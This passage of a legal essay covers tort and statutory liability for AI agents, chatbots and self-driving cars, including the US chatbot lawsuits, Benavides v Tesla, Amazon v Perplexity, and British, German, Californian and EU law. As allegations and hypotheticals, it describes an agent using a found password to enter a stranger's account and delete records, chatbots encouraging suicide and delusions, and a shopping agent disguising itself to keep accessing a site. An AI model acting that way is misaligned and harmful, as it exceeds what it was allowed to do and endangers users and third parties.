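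These answers record what judges are formally allowed to do, not how quickly the law changed. A survey of formal powers would classify French judges as rigid, even though they developed new liability rules from article 1384. Beck and his colleagues treat German law as more adaptable than French law, so their results do not simply separate common-law countries from civil-law countries.

Sorting countries by the origin of their law also has problems. Most countries acquired their legal tradition through conquest or colonisation, and British colonies also acquired Britain's language, schools and trading links, any of which could affect their stock markets. Some scholars add that French legislators restricted judges after the Revolution because they feared that judges of the old regime would obstruct a market economy, which would make the restriction itself an adaptation.

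The data also had errors. In 2010 the legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the 1998 scores for shareholder protection and corrected those of 33 of the 46 countries. With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer had better protection. By then La Porta and several colleagues had built a new index, covering dealings between companies and the people who control them, and common-law countries still scored higher on it.

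*Crafting Social Rules* raises the more basic objection that any general comparison of common law with statute must be inconclusive because each label covers many different processes. That goes a little too far, since all courts, unlike legislatures, must wait for somebody to sue. But it is a fair criticism of studies that reduce a country's legal history to a single label.

### Rules in advance or standards afterwards

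Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, drew a more useful distinction in 1992, between rules and standards. A rule fixes what the law requires before people act, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves a court to decide that afterwards. Legislatures can enact either. The European test of the safety that people are entitled to expect is a standard, and the ten-year limit on claims is a rule. A court can also turn a standard into a rule if later courts follow its first decision closely.

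Someone has to pay to work out what the law should require. With a rule, officials pay once, at the start. With a standard, the parties and the court pay again in every dispute, at least until precedent settles the point. Let *R* be the cost of writing the rule and *r* the cost of resolving each dispute under it, let *S* and *s* be the same costs for a standard, and let *n* be the number of disputes while the law is in force. The rule is cheaper when:

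*R* + *n* × *r* < *S* + *n* × *s*, or *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a detailed rule about AI agents costs $5 million to research and draft, and a general standard costs $500,000. Each dispute costs $20,000 under the rule and $80,000 under the standard. The rule costs $4.5 million more to create but saves $60,000 per dispute, so it is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 75 disputes.

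| Harm over ten years | Disputes | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a standard | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents delete strangers' files | 300 | $11 million | $24.5 million | Rule |
| Agents disable lifts in tall buildings | 5 | $5.1 million | $0.9 million | Standard |

For AI agents, how long a rule lasts may matter as much as how often the harm occurs. If deletions cause 30 disputes a year but new kinds of agent make the rule obsolete after two years, the rule will decide only 60 disputes, and the standard becomes cheaper.

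People who want to obey the law also need to find out what it requires. Suppose 10,000 small firms take legal advice before using agents, and each pays $100 under the rule or $1,000 under the standard. The rule then saves them $9 million, enough to justify the cost of drafting it even if nobody sues. Kaplow therefore counted how often people engage in the activity a law governs, as well as how often that activity causes harm.

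The comparison does not account for mistakes. Officials who write a rule early may know too little about the technology, while a court that applies a standard later knows what happened but may judge it with hindsight. Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simple and standards subtle. A rule can be very detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely.

### Frightened horses

In a 2012 essay on how tort law had absorbed earlier inventions, Kyle Graham argued that the first lawsuits over a new device are a poor guide to later ones. Many early car cases concerned horses that had bolted at the sight or sound of an engine, and such cases disappeared as cars replaced horses. Judges relied on analogies, as Ward did in the Cadillac case.

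Claimants also tended to sue the person using the invention before suing its manufacturer. Claims that the design was unsafe usually came late, since at first there was no better model to compare it with. American courts began to hold carmakers liable for designs that failed to protect people in a crash only in the late 1960s, about seventy years after Americans began buying cars.

Legislators reacted faster to the first problem. Several states soon required motorists to stop when a rider or coachman signalled that his horse was frightened. These rules were sensible and addressed a frequent harm, but they did nothing for people whose wheels collapsed. Detailed statutes written for the AI agent accidents of 2026 could likewise miss other harms, a risk that courts avoid by applying a general standard of reasonable care. But courts can be slow to use that standard. It could in principle have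 covered unsafe car designs, but it went unused against carmakers for decades.

### When lawsuits are not enough

Legislatures can also require precautions directly and send inspectors to check, instead of making somebody pay after harm occurs. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between the two methods. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and it is usually cheaper to run because claims cost money only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

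Suppose a firm's AI agent has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $5,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A firm with only $200,000 to lose expects to pay $2,000 a year in damages and will not buy it. A rich firm will not buy it either if only two in five victims can trace the harm to the firm, because it then expects to pay $4,000 a year.

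A regulator could order both firms to buy the safeguard. But if the order also covers a third firm whose agent is ten times safer, that firm's expected harm is only $1,000, and the order wastes $4,000 a year. The regulator may not be able to tell which firms are safer. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, published the same year, Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Officials can set a modest minimum and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the riskier firms do more.

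All four considerations apply to AI agents, but they favour different approaches. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. Liability is less effective, though, when the firm that deployed the agent is small, as these firms often are, and a stranger harmed by an agent may never learn whose it was.

Liability can also deter too much. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make mistakes, careful firms face unpredictable lawsuits and may abandon useful products. DuPont's withdrawal from implant materials is an example. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk if meeting them lowers a firm's penalties or, in some situations, rules out tort liability. This approach depends on officials knowing enough to set a good standard. If they set a weak one and compliance blocks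 all claims, victims get neither adequate protection nor compensation.

### Lobbying and settling

Companies can influence both judges and legislatures. In his 1977 paper, Rubin recognised that bad rules reliably disappear only if both sides expect the same question to come up again. A developer that faces hundreds of similar claims cares about the precedent as well as the money, while someone injured once usually cares only about the money.

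The developer can therefore settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win. In the example of the hundred states, suppose it settles so often that the rule freeing it from liability reaches a state's highest court in only 5 per cent of years, while it challenges the opposite rule in 20 per cent. This reverses the earlier result, and eighty states end up with the bad rule even though judges still decide at random.

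Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, returned to the role of parties with something at stake, comparing litigation with the organising of interest groups. Lobbying can win more at once because one statute can protect a whole industry, as the 1994 Act did for the makers of small planes. But lobbyists have to persuade a majority, opponents can read the bill, and journalists can report who asked for it. A company that settles needs only the claimant's agreement, often on confidential terms, and leaves no ruling for anyone to criticise. But a settlement binds only one claimant, and the next may refuse to settle.

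Claimants' lawyers partly restore the balance because they also bring many similar cases. The injury lawyers who shared experts and tactics over exploding bottles had as much interest in the next case as the bottlers did. Lawyers can take on a serious injury claim in return for a share of the damages. Families have brought such claims against AI companies, and some have settled. Lawyers won't take a claim over three weeks of lost appointments on those terms unless thousands of people can sue together.

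Selective settlement is therefore likely to distort case law most where agents cause many small financial losses. Scattered victims are also badly placed to lobby, but a consumer organisation can lobby for all of them. BEUC and its allies saw EU legislators adopt disclosure orders and presumptions that no single claimant could have afforded to fight for. They did not get compensation for pure economic loss, where lawsuits are least likely to fill the gap.

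## American lawsuits over chatbots, driver assistance and other software

European legislators defined software as a product in a directive. American judges are deciding whether software is a product one lawsuit at a time, mostly in cases about chatbots and social media, and they disagree. Few of these cases involve agents that act alone, but they will largely determine what a person harmed by such an agent has to prove.

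### Product, service or speech

Section 402A does not define "product", but its examples are physical objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property but also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

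| If a court treats the software as | The victim must prove | The company's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A defect that caused the harm | The design was reasonably safe |
| A service | Carelessness that caused the harm | It took reasonable care |
| Speech | Either of these | The Constitution protects what the software produced |

Whether a chatbot is classed as a product or a service matters most in California, where *Barker* makes a product's manufacturer justify a harmful design. If the chatbot is a service, the victim must show what a careful developer would have done differently, though the developer holds most of the evidence.

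SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that services have traditionally been treated more leniently than products because a service provider deals directly with its customers and does not mass-produce anything, so a customer can more easily prove a mistake. That is true of a surveyor but hardly of ChatGPT, which had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

A separate objection, based on speech, can defeat negligence claims too, because the First Amendment limits the damages courts may award for what people say or publish. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopaedia were not a product, after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly thirty years later in a case about horseradish. The American judges also remarked that software that fails to do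 its job might be a product, but the remark was not binding because they did not need to decide the point.

### A chatbot app in a Florida court

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was speech users had a right to receive. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, as the House of Lords did in *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

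In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. Florida follows section 402A, so she looked at how other courts had dealt with software. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas, images and words as products, for example when parents blamed a violent video game for a killing. But a Florida trial court had allowed a person hit by a Lyft driver to sue over the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted the driver, because the claim was about the app itself, not the ideas in it.

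Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some were about content, such as the characters' sexual conversations with Setzer and their remarks about suicide. Others were about design. The app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters behave like people. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. She therefore treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

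Conway was more cautious about speech, saying only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied on a question Justice Barrett had raised in a Supreme Court case about social media, which was whether a human has made any expressive choice when a company leaves the choosing to an AI.

Conway kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Garcia said that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. The ruling suggests that the user of an app can sue the developer of the model inside it. A component maker is liable only if the component was itself defective or its maker took a substantial part in integrating it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore overstates the ruling when it warns that any developer that lets other firms build on its model could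 be strictly liable for what they make.

The blog's criticism of the line between design and expression is stronger. Nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does, and a chatbot produces words. This is hard to answer for the characters' human mannerisms, which consist of words, but less convincing for the missing age check, which has nothing to do with what the chatbot says. The blog also argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, since the government may not require one. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

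No higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties ninety days to finalise the terms. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies settled several other families' suits at the same time.

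Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It later named a buyer for the platform at just over $32 million and said that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Dupré (2026), in *Futurism*, notes that the company was spending far more on running its platform than it earned, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of the bankruptcy. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of the seller's debts. People whom the old company injured but who had not yet sued may therefore have little to claim against, which is the problem Shavell identified with firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

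### A verdict in negligence

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The jury never considered strict liability because the judge had already rejected the product claims. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that a jury could not apply either of *Barker*'s tests to a social media platform, which people cannot touch and all use differently. She thought that product law dated from a different era, and that applying it here would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She considered negligence flexible enough to handle the claims.

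SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. Each user may see different posts, but the code that selects them is the same for everyone. The judge was right that negligence would work, since the jury found for K.G.M. Her reasons for excluding strict liability are weaker, because Traynor's 1944 arguments for it apply quite well to Instagram, whose users know less about how the feed works than the waitress in his case knew about bottles.

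Other judges applying California law have reached different conclusions. In a case about drug sales on Snapchat, one called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. A federal judge in Oakland, hearing suits much like K.G.M.'s, treated particular features of the platforms as possible products without deciding whether the platforms as a whole were products. Two California courts held that Uber's app provides a transport service, but a federal court held that it is a product.

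### The ChatGPT cases

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits against OpenAI so that a single judge could manage them. His order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), followed a petition covering eight of them. Five of those eight concern deaths, including those of boys aged 16 and 17, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

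The claimants allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market and designed it to make users dependent. They cite its memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy, habit of agreeing with users and tendency to prolong conversations. They plead strict liability for the design and the lack of warnings, as well as negligence and breach of consumer law. Four of the eight also plead negligence per se, in which breaking a statute counts as carelessness. They rely on the section of California's penal code that makes it a crime to deliberately help somebody die by suicide. If that claim succeeds, judge-made law will provide compensation for breach of a standard set by the legislature.

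OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It developed the argument in Florida, where it faces federal suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026 it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

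The judge does not appear to have ruled on that motion yet, and Conway's order in *Garcia* does not bind another trial judge, even one in the same state. OpenAI's argument about factual information is stronger here than in the suicide cases, because someone else chose to commit the crime. That argument would not help the developer of an agent that commits the harmful act itself.

The petitioners wanted one judge partly to avoid inconsistent rulings, but grouping the cases covers only California's state courts. One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusions. Her estate is suing in state court. The son's estate is suing in federal court, where OpenAI has failed to stop the case (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The two courts could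 therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations, as state and federal courts once did in cases about wooden wheels.

Courts can move quickly when somebody is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), combines strict liability with negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver may have to pay for the crash. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued. Within days a judge, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable, ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

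### When a state sues

Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Montana, sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other customers by telling them that its products were safe when they were not.

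Much of the supporting detail, such as hurried safety testing and guardrails that users can easily get around, could appear in a private negligence claim. But states normally bring deception cases under consumer protection statutes, which generally let them seek penalties and court orders without proving that the deception injured a particular person. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

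This approach avoids the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, because a company can also deceive customers about a service. However, penalties usually go to the state, so a bereaved family would still need its own lawsuit. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same allegations, each under its own state's statutes.

### Tesla's share of a crash

Software has caused less legal trouble in cases about cars, because nobody disputes that a car is a product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about sixty miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

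The claimants in *Benavides v Tesla* argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that he had not been watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, and assessed the losses at $129 million. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict.

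Tesla had won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, so the *Benavides* verdict does not show that manufacturers will usually lose. The jury also saw unusually good evidence. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer. Someone whose files were deleted by an agent running on a developer's servers could not recover evidence this way.

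### What jurors do with the machine's share

A jury could divide the blame between McGee and Tesla because the law can hold both liable. A juror may also want to blame the software, which cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the share of blame that people assign to the software. In the study, 199 Americans recruited online each read two of four short stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a voice-cloning scam, a dangerous diet plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent that deletes business files.

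Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. In the story about the deleted files, 37 per cent of answers gave it some fault.

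Three participants began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript, and their second answers show how the AI's share could move.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer of all three** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Company takes the AI's share** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Everyone's share rises in proportion** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Blame moves to the victim and user** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

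If the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share, the company owes $55,000 under the first of these revised answers and $30,000 under the last. If the user has no money, the victim recovers $25,000 less under the last answer than under the first.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 then moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of leaving it all with the company. Some of that shift is arithmetic, because the other parties' percentages have to rise once the AI is removed. When the researchers allowed for this, 26 of 95 answers still shifted extra blame to the victim or the user.

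The researchers wrote two of the stories so that the company was blameless, so participants who declined to blame it in those cases were arguably correct. The form also listed the AI as a party, which may have encouraged people to blame it. Participants heard no lawyers and did not discuss the cases with one another. A competent claimant's lawyer would tell a real jury that the company that deployed the machine is responsible for its mistakes.

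The researchers also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings if they knew the financial consequences. In some states, for example, a victim who is half or more to blame gets no compensation, so a sympathetic juror might settle on 49 per cent. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold of this kind, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that legislatures make careless deployers and users of generative AI each liable for all of the victim's compensation. This would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when a jury assigns the machine's share of the blame to the victim.

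### A shopping agent

The American case closest to the problem of autonomous agents is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon said that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser and continued after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Rather than bringing an ordinary tort claim, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

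Perplexity argued that an agent, such as its own Comet, may do whatever its user may do. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Amazon would probably win its case against Perplexity, because Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Within days an appeals court put her order on hold pending Perplexity's appeal.

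The dispute shows that an old statute can apply to an agent without amendment, at least when the agent's maker has received a clear instruction to stay away. The Act would be harder to use against the architects whose agent deleted a stranger's records by mistake, because it mainly covers intentional access and nobody had told the agent to open that account.

### Rulings that bind only the parties

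No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* adds that courts have not adopted a general theory of what duty AI developers owe or what makes a model defective. The rulings described above come from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

Even a successful appeal might not settle much. Federal judges must now follow a state's judge-made law, which they did not have to do at the time of the Buick and Cadillac cases. A federal appeals court reviewing *Benavides* can therefore only predict how Florida's highest court would rule, and Florida's courts can disagree with that prediction. An appeals ruling in the Perplexity case could bind federal judges across the western states, but only on the meaning of a computer crime statute. The grouped ChatGPT cases are the most likely source of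 a precedent on products, provided that at least one of them is not settled first.

Settlements can easily end cases that could have produced a rule. *Garcia* was the leading American ruling on chatbots, and the defendants settled despite having strong reasons to want it overturned. Within two months of the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla settled two California suits over fatal crashes in 2019. Each settlement was probably sensible for the people involved.

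The American Law Institute could in theory give judges a text to copy, as it did with section 402A. It began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, led by the New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld. The Institute chose to write Principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures, because there were too few judgments to summarise in a Restatement. Prosser had drafted section 402A, published in 1965, despite a shortage of cases. The Institute does not appear to have approved any text for judges to adopt yet.

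Claimants' lawyers reply that companies change their behaviour long before an appeals court rules. After the *Garcia* ruling, the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the family, hoped that it would force Silicon Valley to "pump the brakes". Six months after the ruling, in November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the parents of the 16-year-old sued, before any court had ruled in their case. The timing is good evidence that the lawsuits mattered, although regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies. But both changes were voluntary, both companies had attracted unusual publicity, and no precedent requires a less visible firm to do the same.

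### Speed, predictability and reach so far

American judges have left the legal status of software open since at least 1991. Less than three years have passed since Setzer's death, a far shorter period than any in the history of coaches and cars, but there is still no general rule. Courts have made early procedural rulings quickly, but appeals take longer.

It is hard to predict whether a court will treat a particular piece of software as a product. The answer can depend on the judge and on whether the complaint focuses on the software's features or its words. Lawyers advising carmakers face less uncertainty, because the only serious dispute is over whether the design was reasonable and how much of the fault belongs to the driver.

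Negligence has adapted most easily to the new technology, as the judge in K.G.M.'s case predicted. Product liability law has covered software inside a car without difficulty, but has only partly covered standalone software. An agent that acts should raise fewer legal problems than a chatbot, because deleting a file is not expression. If the physiotherapist sued in Florida, a judge who followed Conway would probably call the agent a product. The physiotherapist would then face the rule that Traynor applied to the bouncing truck in 1965, under which a business cannot recover purely financial losses through strict liability.

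## Statutes and bills written for self-driving vehicles and AI

Legislators can assign responsibility before many accidents happen, whereas American judges could not consider who is responsible for a chatbot until someone had been harmed and sued. Legislators did this first for self-driving cars and have had much less success with AI in general.

### One crash under two British Acts

British drivers must insure against injuring other people, but the insurance traditionally pays only if the driver is liable, usually for carelessness. When a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat may have done nothing wrong, and a cyclist it hits would have to claim against the manufacturer. According to the official notes to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, compulsory insurance had always aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly. Parliament kept that aim by making the insurer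 pay the victim first when a self-driving car causes an accident.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The Act came into force on 21 April 2021. James Goudkamp, a tort scholar at Oxford, calls it by far the most significant British development on civil liability for such cars.

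The *Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) deals with responsibility for the driving itself. Ministers may authorise a car to drive itself only if a company takes on the role of "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive safely and legally. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

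Suppose both Acts are fully in force, and Priya is reading in the driving seat while her car drives itself through Leicester after dark. The car runs a red light and hits Tom, who is cycling without lights. His injuries and lost wages come to £40,000, and his ruined bicycle cost £3,000. Because he had no lights, a court would reduce his compensation, say by a quarter, so Priya's insurer would pay him £32,250.

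Tom has to prove his losses and that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but he does not need to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. When a court compares Tom's fault with the car's, the 2018 Act also requires it to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. This settles who bears the machine's share of the blame, which American jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues sometimes moved to the victim.

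To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer must prove a defect or negligence, which Tom did not have to do, and it can get back no more than the manufacturer would have owed him. If it fails, it bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums. An insurer is better placed than a cyclist to bring such a claim because it can compare many crashes and cares about the precedent.

Priya commits no offence when the car runs the light, because the 2024 Act protects the person in charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She could lose that protection if she had not taken over in time when the car asked her to, or if she had tampered with it so that it would drive itself where it was not authorised to. The company is responsible for the red light instead. Ministers can fine it, order changes, suspend the car's authorisation or issue a redress notice requiring the company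 to make up for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm CMS, describes the insurer's payment and the redress notice as working side by side.

| Result of the crash | Who answers for it | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's injuries and bicycle | Priya's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer | 2018 |
| Priya's sprained wrist | Her insurer, unless the crash was wholly due to her letting the car drive itself when it was unsuitable | 2018 |
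| Damage to Priya's car | Nobody under either Act; it depends on her policy | – |
| The red light | The company | 2024 |
| Motorists stuck for two hours | The company, if ministers issue a redress notice | 2024 |

Tort law would give the stuck motorists nothing. A redress notice could, but the decision belongs to ministers, and the motorists cannot demand one.

If Priya had ignored a software update she knew was critical for safety, the insurer would still have to pay Tom, though it could recover the money from her as far as her policy allowed. Under Directive 2024/2853, a victim cannot hold a manufacturer liable for the lack of an update that the manufacturer supplied but the owner failed to install. The insurer's duty to pay protects Tom better because it applies whether Priya or the manufacturer was at fault.

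Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that the rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, and that consultation on the principles for judging safety ran until 9 September. The government expects to bring in the rest from the second half of 2027. Companies have been slow to use the part in force. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars Wayve supplies to Uber run under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver. The government does not appear to have listed any car as self-driving under the 2018 Act, so no court has had to apply that Act.

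### Why Germany needed fewer new rules

German legislators could rely on a much older statute. Since 1909 the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, has been strictly liable for injuries it causes on the road, regardless of how anyone drove. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. If Priya's car had hit Tom in Leipzig, he could have claimed under the same rule as someone hit by an ordinary car.

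The German amendments therefore mainly concern who may use automated cars and how. In 2017 parliament allowed drivers to turn their attention away while the car drives, provided they stay ready to take over. It also doubled the ceilings on the keeper's strict liability, to €10 million for injuries in one accident. In 2021 it allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, overseen by a human technical supervisor who can switch them off remotely.

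Germany also dealt with evidence earlier than Britain did. Its 2017 amendments require automated cars to record whether the person or the system was in control. Herbert Smith Freehills, in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, pointed out that the British Act of 2018 did not cover collecting or sharing such data, apparently because the government was waiting for international rules. This gap would have most affected insurers trying to recover money from manufacturers. The 2024 Act lets ministers require companies to share data with insurers. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information can also be punished under the Act by up to fourteen years in prison if somebody then dies or is seriously injured.

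Britain and Germany thus reached nearly the same result for the victim from different legal traditions. German legislators had less to change because German law already made a car's keeper liable, and a driverless car still has a keeper.

### California removes one defence

California's legislators left ordinary liability rules in place but barred one argument. Under section 1714.46, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI, quoted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. That includes chatbots, agents and self-driving cars, but probably not a thermostat that follows a fixed rule.

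The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant that had won with this argument. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

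One of the bill's sponsors argued that the state could not "wait decades for litigation to unfold". The opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Shortly before the final votes, the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the resulting prohibition "narrow but targeted".

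Suppose the architects whose agent wiped the physiotherapist's records were in California. They could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agent had acted on its own. They could still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected a request to cut a storage bill to lead the agent into a stranger's account, and they could blame the contractor who left the password in the folder. The physiotherapist would still have to establish duty, breach and causation, and persuade the court that her loss was of a kind it compensates. Section 1714.46 also leaves open whether the agent is a product.

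Evidence about foreseeability may be hard to separate from the forbidden defence, because "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do" is close to "the agent did it by itself". Judges will have to decide when such evidence amounts to that defence, and until they do, lawyers cannot be sure how much the statute changed.

### The European directive that never passed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) gave an unusually direct argument against leaving AI liability to judges. The Commission expected national courts to adapt their rules "on an ad hoc basis" to reach a just result for each victim. Businesses would then be unable to predict their liability or insure against it, especially if they sold in several countries. The Commission had been preparing a response since 2018, when it set up an expert group. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability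 for the operators of high-risk AI. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation considered this disproportionate. The Commission left strict liability for a later review and instead proposed to help claimants prove fault.

The draft articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022), worked in steps. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, a use the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and the system rejects Marta. She suspects that the employer ignored the instructions for monitoring the system.

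1. Marta asks the employer for its records. If it refuses and she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order disclosure, even before she sues.
2. If she sues and the employer still disobeys, the court presumes that it breached the duty she was trying to prove.
3. If it is reasonably likely that this breach influenced the rejection, the court presumes that it did.
4. Marta must still prove that the rejection caused her loss.

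The employer could rebut both presumptions. The directive might also not have covered Marta if a recruiter had made the final decision after seeing the system's score. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone criticises that limit because people often follow a machine's recommendation without checking it, though she thinks judges could have narrowed the limit.

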